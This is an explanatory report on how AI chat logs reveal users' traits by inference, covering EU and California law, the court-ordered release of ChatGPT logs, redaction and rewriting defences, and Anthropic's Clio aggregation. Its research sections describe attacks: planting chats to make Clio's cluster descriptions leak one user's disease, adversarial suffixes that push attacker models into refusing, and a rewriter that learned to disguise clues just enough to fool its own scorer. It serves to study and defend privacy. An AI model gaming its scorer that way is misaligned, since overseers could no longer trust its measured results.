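### When a clue counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing traits such as a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 9 covers a trait that nobody has stated.

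The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian law against conflicts of interest. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and that an official body published the declarations online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait, in the words of Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

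This covers a lot of the ordinary conversation that a provider handles. A man who asks for birthday present ideas for his husband reveals his sexual orientation, and someone who asks what to eat on dialysis reveals an illness. The court ruled in 2023, in a case involving Meta, that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole set. On a strict reading, that would include most long chat histories.

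The court has not settled how strong a clue has to be. A husband's name leaves little doubt, but the mention of miso paste was only weak evidence that a student was Asian. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, the court held that an order for medicine counts as health data even though the customer might be buying it for someone else. That suggests a fairly low threshold, though the miso paste probably still wouldn't meet it. In the Meta case, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a wrong guess about someone's religion can also fall under Article 9.

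Income, age and sex are not on the Article 9 list, so the bank's guess about income is personal data but gets only the ordinary level of protection. If a researcher's redacted copy is truly anonymous, Article 9 does not apply to it, however intimate the conversations are.

### The same chats in different hands

Whether a redacted copy is anonymous can depend on who has it. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors for their views on compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key linking the two, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would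 receive their comments.

The Court of Justice ruled that the comments were personal data for the board, because they expressed their authors' opinions and the board knew who the authors were. But according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the court rejected the supervisor's view that coded data is always personal, even for someone who can't break the code. Whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could realistically identify their authors. According to the legal journal eucrim, the board had to tell people about Deloitte in either case, because that duty arose when the board collected the comments and depended on what the board knew.

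The table applies this ruling and the EDPB's draft to a set of chats.

| Who has the chats | Whose ability to identify users matters | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, with account details | The provider's | Personal |
| A contractor analysing redacted chats for the provider | The provider's | Personal |
| An independent researcher with a redacted copy | The researcher's, and that of anyone likely to obtain the copy | Anonymous only if none of them could realistically identify a user |
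| Anyone, after publication online | That of everyone who might look, including journalists and friends | Personal if any of them could realistically identify a user |

The researcher can't rely on not wanting to identify anyone. The EDPB warns against taking a lack of motivation into account, because it is hard to prove and can change. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and Li's attempts to identify scientists from their interviews already cost little.

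A dataset as a whole is anonymous only if no one in it is identifiable. If a few people are identifiable and the holder does not treat their records separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset. If even some of Wen and Li's 43 claimed identifications are correct, the published Anthropic interviews would probably count as personal data in Europe.

Chats also contain information about people other than the user. In a letter to the European Commission about plans to make Google share search data with its rivals, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, pointed out that the planned anonymisation concerned only the person who typed the search. The GDPR still applies to data about anyone else mentioned in the search. Similarly, redacting a tenant's chats could make them anonymous for her but leave in personal data about her landlord.

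### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if another company could. The Commission said this would write the court's case law into the regulation.

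The Commission's proposal went further than the court had. The EDPB reads the case law to mean that data becomes indirectly personal for a company likely to pass it to someone who can identify the person. The Commission wanted to rule that out. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

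From February 2026, member states opposed the new definition. A compromise text of May 21 deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On October 21 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds wording on coded data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed a position by then. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. Negotiations on a final text can begin only once Parliament has a position, so the present definition still applies.

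The outcome matters more for researchers and advertising trackers than for AI providers. A provider knows who its account holders are, so its guesses about them would be personal data under either definition.

### California's right to see a guess

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile can cover such things as preferences, behaviour, attitudes and intelligence.

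In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that people may see inferences a business has generated itself, if the business drew them from information of a kind listed in the act and used them to create a profile. It makes no difference whether the business got the underlying facts from the person, bought them or found them in public records. A business may keep its algorithm secret, but it must justify withholding the inference itself as a trade secret. The opinion carries weight with courts but does not bind them.

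A user in California could therefore ask a provider whether it has recorded her as having a low income. But if the model assumes she is poor while writing one reply and nobody stores the assumption, there may be no profile for her to see. She can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information about her, but her right to deletion covers information the business collected from her, which does not clearly include its own guesses.

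The act also lets people limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but only if the business handles it to infer characteristics about them. This condition probably explains the wording of OpenAI's promise about sensitive data.

California's test is stricter than HIPAA's for a redacted copy. Information is de-identified only if it cannot reasonably be used to "infer information about, or otherwise be linked to, a particular consumer". The business must also promise publicly not to re-identify it, and must bind recipients by contract. If "a particular consumer" includes an unnamed person who wrote a set of chats, few redacted chat logs would pass. If it means only someone the reader could identify, the test is much closer to the European one.

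### A right to reasonable inferences

Seeing what a company has inferred about you is of limited use if the company never has to justify it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. For example, the Court of Justice held in 2014 that an official's legal analysis of an application for a residence permit was not the applicant's personal data. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data, but it limited the candidate's rights over them.

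Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or threaten someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. Afterwards, the person affected could challenge the inference.

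In the credit card example, the provider would have to justify using messages about rent to decide who sees a financial offer. It could probably show that income is relevant to a credit card. It would struggle to show that the method is reliable, since 44% of the people who were not shown the offer earned enough to qualify. The requirement covers only high-risk inferences, so it would not apply to the assistant that guessed a pupil's age from a Year 8 science test.

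Companies can object that such explanations would expose trade secrets and help people game the system. The Court of Justice has since weakened this objection. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and in 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If the credit agency claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

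The law already limits some decisions based on inferences, and another objection is that this is enough. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, which brings it under stricter rules. But those rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and withholding an advert from someone may not qualify.

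The reliability requirement would also force a provider to collect more personal data, because it could prove that its guesses about income are accurate only by comparing them with users' real incomes. And a reliable method would not help the 180 people whose low income the system guessed correctly. They could object only that their messages were not an acceptable basis for the guess, and under the proposal, regulators and courts would decide what is acceptable. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, that objection fails if the provider obtained the messages legitimately.

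### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York has tested what de-identification means for a large set of chat logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They first asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted that number. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

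De-identification here meant that OpenAI used software to remove names, contact details and other identifying or private information, such as passwords, from the sample and kept the rest of each conversation. This is closer to HIPAA's list of identifiers than to the European standard of anonymity. In its draft, the EDPB warns organisations not to call data "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable.

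OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It also objected that whole conversations reveal more than single questions and answers, and that users had not expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The publishers replied that they needed the full sample to measure how often copying occurs and to answer OpenAI's claim that they had manipulated ChatGPT into producing their examples. Conversations without copied text were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

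Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She accepted that users have a privacy interest but found that three safeguards protected it: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order restricted who could see it and what they could do with it.

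District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he pointed out that ChatGPT's users had given their messages to the company voluntarily. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive way of providing the evidence.

Neither judge had to find that the logs were anonymous, because American courts weigh privacy against the need for evidence and can order the release of personal data under restrictions. The protective order therefore matters more than the redaction. An expert for the publishers who reads a conversation about rent and a student loan can still infer that the writer is young and short of money, but the order forbids using that guess outside the case.

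## What can stop inference from the conversation itself?

The kind of redaction OpenAI used on the 20 million ChatGPT logs blocks simple linkage by removing names and addresses that a reader could look up. It does much less to prevent inference, because people reveal most of their traits through what they talk about and how they write.

A typical redaction tool masks words that resemble names, places, dates or account numbers, but the remaining text can still reveal personal details. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who walked over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. The comment mentions no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, so the writer was probably living in Glendale, Arizona. Similarly, if someone writes that they are 25 and were 9 when the first iPhone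 came out, a tool can delete the 25, but a reader who knows the iPhone came out in 2007 can still work out that the writer was born in about 1998.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no redaction tool can find everything private in a text, and that a tool strict enough to try might delete nearly all of the text. Redaction also leaves behind topic and style, including gendered grammar, which may help explain why Llama could still infer most ChatGPT users' gender from filtered histories.

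Redaction helps more when people reveal their traits through names and places. Staab and colleagues found that Microsoft's redaction tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy at inferring traits from real Reddit comments from 86.7% to 66.3%. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tested the same company's tool on invented comments with few explicit identifiers, using GLM-5, a 2026 Chinese model, as the attacker. Accuracy fell only from 62% to 61%. Accuracy on location fell from 47% to 36%, but guesses about age, education, income and marital status became slightly more accurate, probably by chance.

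Redaction can also fail against linkage if the attacker already knows a few facts about the person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's tool to redact patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Their attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the description, and searched for the redacted description that fitted them best. On average, this attacker could still recover 74% of the original information. Much of it was probably symptoms and medical history, which the tool is not meant to remove but which an attacker can read after finding the right record.

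### Rewriting until the guess fails

Staab and colleagues proposed using two language models to anonymise text. The first, the adversary, infers the writer's traits and explains which clues it used. The second uses that explanation to remove the clues or make them vaguer, for example by changing "my husband and I" to "my partner and I". The adversary then tries again, with access only to the new version. This repeats until the adversary can no longer infer any of the traits, or for a fixed number of rounds.

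Suppose the student with the mouldy room had also given a name and a city. The table shows an invented example of what redaction and two rounds of rewriting might do to the message.

| Version | Text | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | hi its sam in leeds. ive got placement on the ward at 7, can you help me write to my landlord mr hart? hes put my room up to £650 and my student loan doesnt come in till september. mum says to mention the mould | Name, city and everything below |
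| Redacted | hi its NAME in PLACE. ive got placement on the ward at 7, can you help me write to my landlord NAME? hes put my room up to £650 and my student loan doesnt come in till september. mum says to mention the mould | Lives in Britain, probably a student nurse aged 18 to 24, short of money |
| First rewrite | I have an early start tomorrow. Can you help me write to my landlord? He has raised my rent to £650 and I can't pay the increase until next month. I also want to mention the mould. | Lives in Britain, rents, short of money |
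| Second rewrite | Please help me write to my landlord. I need more time to pay a rent increase, and there is a damp problem. | Rents, short of money |

In the first round, the adversary would point to the ward, the student loan and the mother. In the second, it would point to the pound sign and the spelling of "mould". It could then guess that the writer is short of money, but the rewriter can't hide that without removing the request.

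The second rewrite also makes the assistant less useful. Sam can easily add the landlord's name and the new rent to the finished letter by hand. But the rewrite no longer shows which country's tenancy law applies, so the assistant can't say whether the increase is legal. It would be better to leave in "I live in England", which is true of tens of millions of people, and take out the ward and the loan.

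Users could often leave a lot out of their prompts. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for how much sensitive detail could be removed from prompts without making the answers unacceptably worse. For open-ended requests to GPT-5, the search could delete 86% of the sensitive details and make another 9% vaguer, but a very small model needed 70% of the details left unchanged. Predicting what can be removed before sending a message is harder than finding it by trial and error. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that models detect personal details adequately but struggle to tell which ones a question needs.

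### How well the loop works

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as adversary, rewriter and final attacker. The attacker's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five, compared with 66.3% for redaction. Using one model for all three jobs could make the method look better than it is, but the researchers report similar results with other attackers.

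Rewriting also did less damage to the text than redaction. Fifty people compared samples of invented comments and judged 93% of the rewritten ones usable in an online conversation, but only 37% of the redacted ones, which were full of masked words. The rewritten texts still lost some of their original meaning, and raters scored how well they preserved it at 0.79 out of 1 after one round of rewriting and 0.67 after three.

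The loop hid precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after redaction. It could name the right country in 46.1% of cases, compared with 59.2% after redaction. Rewriting may therefore protect people better against re-identification than against inference, because knowing someone's city narrows a search far more than knowing their country.

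Some traits can be inferred from the subject of the text. The researchers describe a case where the rewriter removed every mention of the author's sex from comments about shades of lipstick, but the attacker still correctly guessed "female". Nobody can remove that clue without changing the subject. But part of the remaining 41.6% must be guesses that the attacker could have got right from general statistics without the text, so the rewritten comments reveal less than that figure suggests.

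### "Stop Tracking Me"

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the rewriter two more hints. One is a list of the words that a small language model relied on most just before guessing the trait. The other is a step-by-step account of how the adversary reached its guess, with the words that support each step.

When GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the guessing, the original loop reduced the accuracy of the guesses on a set of invented comments from 68% to 37%, and the new version reduced it to 27%. A language model also scored the rewritten text for usefulness, based on how well it kept its meaning, read naturally and avoided made-up details. The new version scored 81 out of 100, compared with 92 for the original loop. When the stronger GPT-4o did both tasks, the new version had no advantage on these comments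 (27%, compared with 26% for the original loop), although it did better on a second set.

The results also varied a lot between traits. These are the figures for an attacker using Llama 2.

| Trait | Correct guesses from the original text | Correct guesses after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
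| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

An accuracy of 53% on gender is close to a coin toss, so rewriting may have removed nearly everything the text revealed about gender. The income result is harder to interpret because the paper gives no population baseline.

One of the paper's own examples shows what a user gives up. The writer was "a bloke in Montreal" who had spent his teenage years imagining himself as James Bond. The rewritten version describes him as a person in a city who liked some famous films, so it would be useless to someone who wanted to talk about Bond. The attacker's guess also changed from male to female.

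The paper's most striking result, an accuracy below 5%, depends on a different method. A program randomly changes a short string of text until it makes an attacking model reply that it can't answer. The user then adds this string to the end of a message. The program needs the model's next-word probabilities, so the researchers could build these strings only for open models. The message still contains all its clues. When the attacker first had GPT-4o remove any strange text, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% with no defence. A provider could clean messages in the same way, so this method offers little protection against providers.

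### A rewriter that stays on the device

A user who sends a message to GPT-4o for rewriting has already given the original to OpenAI. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "privacy paradox". Running the rewriter on the user's own device would avoid the problem, but small models do the job badly. In the paper's test with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the loop of guessing and rewriting reduced a lively story to a bland summary, because the small adversary kept reporting clues that revealed little or did not exist. The paper therefore adds a third step, in which the model checks whether each guess is supported before the rewriter acts on it, since checking a guess is often easier for a model than making a good one.

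Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh instead trained a model of the same size to rewrite comments better. It produced eight versions of each comment, and a fixed copy of the model scored them. Versions scored higher if the copy could guess less about the writer, and lower if they lost the comment's meaning. In one experiment, the researchers penalised versions only when the copy guessed correctly. The rewriter then learned to disguise clues just well enough to make the copy guess wrong, and a stronger attacker could still guess correctly from many of the disguised clues. The final method therefore penalises any version that lets the copy guess confidently, even if the guess is wrong.

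This table compares the result with a rewriter that runs on a provider's servers. GLM-5 both made the guesses and scored how much of the meaning survived.

| Rewriter | Correct guesses | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, on Anthropic's servers | 37% | 76% |
| Local model, best balance | 26% | 61% |
| Local model, most private setting | 20% | 42% |

The 20% figure overstates how well the most private setting protects people. The attacker identified gender correctly in only 25% of cases, but always guessing the more common gender, without reading the text, would have been right at least half the time. At this setting, the text had also lost more than half its meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested five levels of strictness on several commercial models and likewise found that accuracy and usefulness fell together.

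The local model is also slow. A full round took about 14 seconds, which is too long for a quick question. The researchers trained it on eight traits, which do not include health or politics, and they warn against treating its output as a guarantee of anonymity. A formal guarantee requires another method, such as adding random noise to the text.

### Can people do it themselves?

Users could protect themselves without a tool if they noticed what their messages reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 Americans to find out whether they do. The researchers chose 32 short invented comments, each of which revealed one of eight traits to a language model. Each participant read four of them and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. The researchers then told the participant the right answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide the trait.

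Participants recognised the trait a comment revealed 48% of the time, and random answers would have scored 40%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% recognised the trait in all four comments, while 14% missed every one.

Their rewrites blocked the guess 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, blocked it 50% of the time. The researchers also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in a prompt and replaces them with placeholders or vaguer words. Placeholders worked in 24% of cases and vaguer words in 12%, excluding the 22% of comments in which Rescriber found nothing to change. Across all 32 comments, placeholders seem to have protected six and vaguer words three. Rescriber's makers designed it to remove stated details, so this was a hard test for it.

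People would probably do worse in real chats, because nobody would tell them which trait to hide. If they noticed 48% of the revealing traits and hid 28% of those, they would protect about one in seven.

Most people reworded the comment but left the clue in place. One participant changed a taxi driver's remark about "driving them around" to giving people rides, which still revealed the job. Another replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which worked because "MBA" was itself the clue. Tools can make the same mistake. Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married, reasoning that people with families often are.

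A warning before a message is sent could help people spot the clue that reveals something private. In *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark private phrases in about 250,000 real chatbot queries, then trained small models to do the same on a user's device. The best accuracy for deciding whether a query revealed anything private was 87.6%. The best F1 was 74.3% for picking out the right phrases and only 44.7% for explaining what they revealed. The University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes the study as preliminary.

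These warnings would catch only some of the clues used for inference. The researchers told GPT-4o to mark phrases that plainly reveal something about the user and to leave out anything speculative. A model trained on those labels might flag Sam's student loan but probably not the spelling of "mould". People may also start to ignore the warnings if they see them too often. Zeng and colleagues found private information in nearly a third of the conversations in one collection of shared chats.

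### What the provider can still do

An assistant has to read a message to answer it, so rewriting the message can hide from the provider only what the answer doesn't need. Rewriting also doesn't hide which account sent the message. Other defences let a model read the message but limit what the provider learns, keeps or does as a result.

| Defence | Can the provider infer traits from the message? | What the defence limits |
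|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off | Yes | Use of old chats and notes in new replies |
| Temporary session | Yes | How long the provider keeps the chat |
| Unlinked session | Yes, but without knowing whose they are | Adding the guess to a person's account |
| Small model on the user's device | No, because it never receives the message | All inference by the provider |
| Sealed hardware | Its model can, but its staff and other systems can't | Reading, storing or reusing the chat |
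| Binding limits on use | Yes | What the provider may do with the guess |

Switching memory off stops the assistant from carrying a note about Sam's money problems into a later chat about holidays. It does not delete the earlier chat or stop the provider from analysing it. OpenAI's advert system and age prediction, for example, use information other than saved memories.

A temporary session keeps the chat out of the user's history, and the provider deletes it later. Until then, the provider still has the text. Unless its rules forbid it, the provider can also keep a guess about the user for longer than the message it was based on. A court can order a company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

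In an unlinked session, an intermediary hides who sent the message. The provider can still infer that the writer is a student nurse but has no account to attach the guess to. This protection fails if the message identifies the writer or if the provider can match it to earlier chats, as Pham and colleagues sometimes did.

Users also have to find these settings and turn them on. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* reports that opt-out controls are often hard to find or ineffective. Wang and colleagues cite a British study in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls.

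Running the whole assistant on the user's device is the only one of these defences that stops the provider's inference altogether. The local model may still work out that Sam is a student, but the provider learns nothing as long as the app sends it no data. Duan and colleagues ran models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. But such models give worse answers than the best ones. If the app passes difficult questions to a larger model online, that model's provider can draw inferences from them.

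Sealed hardware is meant to let people use a large model without the company reading their messages. The server decrypts a message only inside a protected part of its processor, which the server's operator can't look into. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed record of the software running there. The model can still infer things about the user, as Llama 2 did, and those inferences can still affect its answer. The company can't collect them unless the software sends them out, so independent experts have to inspect the software. The hardware also has to withstand attack, and researchers have broken several designs in the laboratory.

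Binding limits on use allow the inference but forbid some uses of it. A law, a contract or a court can impose them, as with the protective order on the ChatGPT logs. They suit guesses that improve an answer, such as the pupil's age in the question about the sky, because the assistant can use the guess in its reply but the provider can't use it for anything else.

In the credit card example, a ban on using chats to choose who sees financial offers would protect both the people whose low income the system guessed correctly and those it misjudged. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see how a provider chooses its offers. An auditor could open pairs of accounts that ask the same questions with different hints about income, then compare the offers each one gets. This could reveal that the provider used its guess about income to choose offers, but not that it stored or sold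 the guess.

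## Does aggregation protect people whose chats are studied?

Most people who study chat logs want to know how many people ask about rent, or how often an assistant annoys its users, rather than what any one user wrote. Aggregation gives them figures about groups and withholds the chats. If it works, a reader can learn that thousands of people asked for help with a landlord, but not that any particular person did.

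Counting chats is easy when a company has chosen the categories in advance, but harder when it wants to discover uses that nobody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to discover such uses. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the system to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for something without showing who searched.

### From a chat to a group

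Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. The right-hand column of this table shows what happens to Sam's message about the rent and the mould in an invented run.

| Step | What Clio does | What is left of Sam's message |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A small model describes the request in one or two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns | The user wants help writing to a landlord about a rent increase and mould |
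| Cluster | A program turns the summaries into embeddings and groups the closest ones | One of 900 chats about problems with landlords |
| Drop small clusters | Clio discards clusters with too few chats or too few accounts | The cluster stays, because the chats come from 850 accounts |
| Describe | A larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a name and a short description | "Help tenants write to their landlords" |
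| Check | A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes any that fail | The description passes |

Clio then sorts the clusters under broader headings. Analysts see the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, but not the conversations themselves. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly to include anything that could identify one person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

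### Why a minimum size is not k-anonymity

Dropping small clusters sets a minimum number of accounts, like the k in k-anonymity, but gives weaker protection. Under k-anonymity, rows must match exactly, whereas the chats in a cluster are only similar, and a model describes them in its own words. If one of the 900 tenants mentions that his landlord is a bishop and the model includes that detail in the description, the other 899 chats don't help hide the tenant. Under k-anonymity, the data holder would have had to remove the detail because no other row contains it.

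A data holder can check a table for k-anonymity by counting rows, but free text has no similar test because any detail in it can be a quasi-identifier, as with the Netflix ratings. Tamkin and colleagues accept that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio's descriptions, so they rely on tests of the result and on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Urania* (2025), however, describes a similar system with differential privacy.

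### Anthropic's own tests

In the main privacy test, a model rated text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the text could identify a person, 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 means it might narrow the search to a few thousand people. Anthropic counts 1 and 2 as private.

About 10% of the original conversations contained private information by this standard, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. But there are far fewer descriptions than conversations, so the lack of lower scores is weaker evidence than it seems. If there were 100 descriptions, a system that failed 3% of the time would still produce no failures about one time in twenty.

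The result also depends on what the rating model can recognise. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details such as names, addresses and financial information, and it classified 98% of them correctly. The test doesn't show whether the model would also detect a description that identifies a person only to someone who already knows them.

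A simpler test is to plant unique strings in the chats and search for them in the published descriptions. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 invented conversations, adding strings such as fake email addresses and phone numbers to many of them. When the descriptions quoted example chats, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings (96.2%) revealed at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted only a few chats.

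Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a program to redact text that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. Nothing leaked, which is unsurprising because the program was designed to recognise the planted strings. The test also doesn't show how much the minimum cluster size helped. Because that minimum counted conversations rather than people, all the conversations in a cluster could have come from one user.

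The 96.2% figure doesn't apply to Clio, which rewrites chats instead of quoting them and counts accounts as well as conversations. But one person can open many accounts, so the number of accounts can overstate the number of people.

### An outsider who adds chats

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens if an attacker contributes to the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection, plus invented medical chats. The attacker wanted to find out which of 47 diseases a particular user had mentioned. The attacker knew the user's age, sex and one symptom, and could read the cluster descriptions, open accounts and add chats.

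Chats added by an attacker count towards the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50 and the attacker supplies 49 of the chats, one other person's chat is enough to meet it, and that person is not hidden among other users.

The researchers repeated the attack for 100 invented users, with Clio running on four families of models. The table below shows the version in which the attacker named a disease only when a description seemed to reveal it. The last column shows how often a language model named the right disease for the same users when given only their age, sex and symptom.

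| Models running Clio | Users for whom the attacker named a disease | Precision | Precision without Clio's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 98% | 20% |
| Llama | 20 of 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 100% | 24% |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack works in up to 65% of cases, comes from Qwen models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude, the figure is 17%. That is still a serious leak for the users affected, because the attacker could be nearly certain of the answer.

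The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of users in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have used between 250,000 and about two million conversations, so the success rate would probably be even lower. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy system should protect every user, even if the attack succeeds for only 2% of them.

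The final check did not help. The researchers gave the rating model 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It rated more than half of them 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and sex are common facts. But common facts, such as a birth date and a postcode, can identify someone when combined.

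Some of this may not count as a failure by Clio's own rules. The instructions for the summaries forbid names, locations, contact details "and so on", but don't mention illness, which anyone studying health questions would want left in. Before any attack, Claude's summaries kept the disease in 49% of the medical chats and the user's sex in 53%. Annamalai and colleagues answer that Anthropic's definition of private information is much broader than its instructions. They also used the attack to recover API keys, which are passwords for software and don't belong in a public report, from 56 of 100 invented coding chats.

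### The outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They say the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given outsiders more access. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic has since published these results.

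Before publication, Anthropic gave the cluster descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the description echoed the project's own wording, but could not link it to any person or small group.

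This is good evidence that a stranger can't identify users by reading the published descriptions. It provides little evidence about CLIOPATRA, because the specialists received finished descriptions and couldn't add chats beforehand.

Anthropic considers an attack using added chats possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to add chats or what the researchers would ask. The added chats would also have to be drawn in the random sample, land in the same cluster and get past both automatic and human checks.

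Annamalai and colleagues were not persuaded, pointing out that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and add chats to suit it. They also cite Anthropic's own reports of misuse as evidence that attackers already send huge numbers of automated messages. Anthropic considers the possibility of a dishonest researcher, but assumes that such a person could only ask harmful questions, which its staff would notice. It considers only outsiders adding chats, but someone who both asked harmful questions and added chats would face fewer obstacles.

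Random sampling still seems a strong obstacle. If a study uses one conversation in every 1,000, an attacker would have to send about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. A determined attacker might manage that by automating the chats, but the target's own chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. Anthropic is therefore probably right that the attack is a poor way to spy on a chosen person, at least if that person has discussed the secret in only a few chats. But this protection comes from sampling, so it would disappear if a provider analysed every chat.

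### How large should a group be?

After the audit, Anthropic said it would raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. There is no agreed minimum. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, reports only figures that cover more than 200 users. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) examines the search data that Google must share under EU law. The European Commission raised one minimum for that data from 50 users to 1,000 between April and July 2026. Annamalai and colleagues report the minimum for OpenAI's study of ChatGPT.

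| Data | Minimum | What the minimum counts |
|---|---|---|
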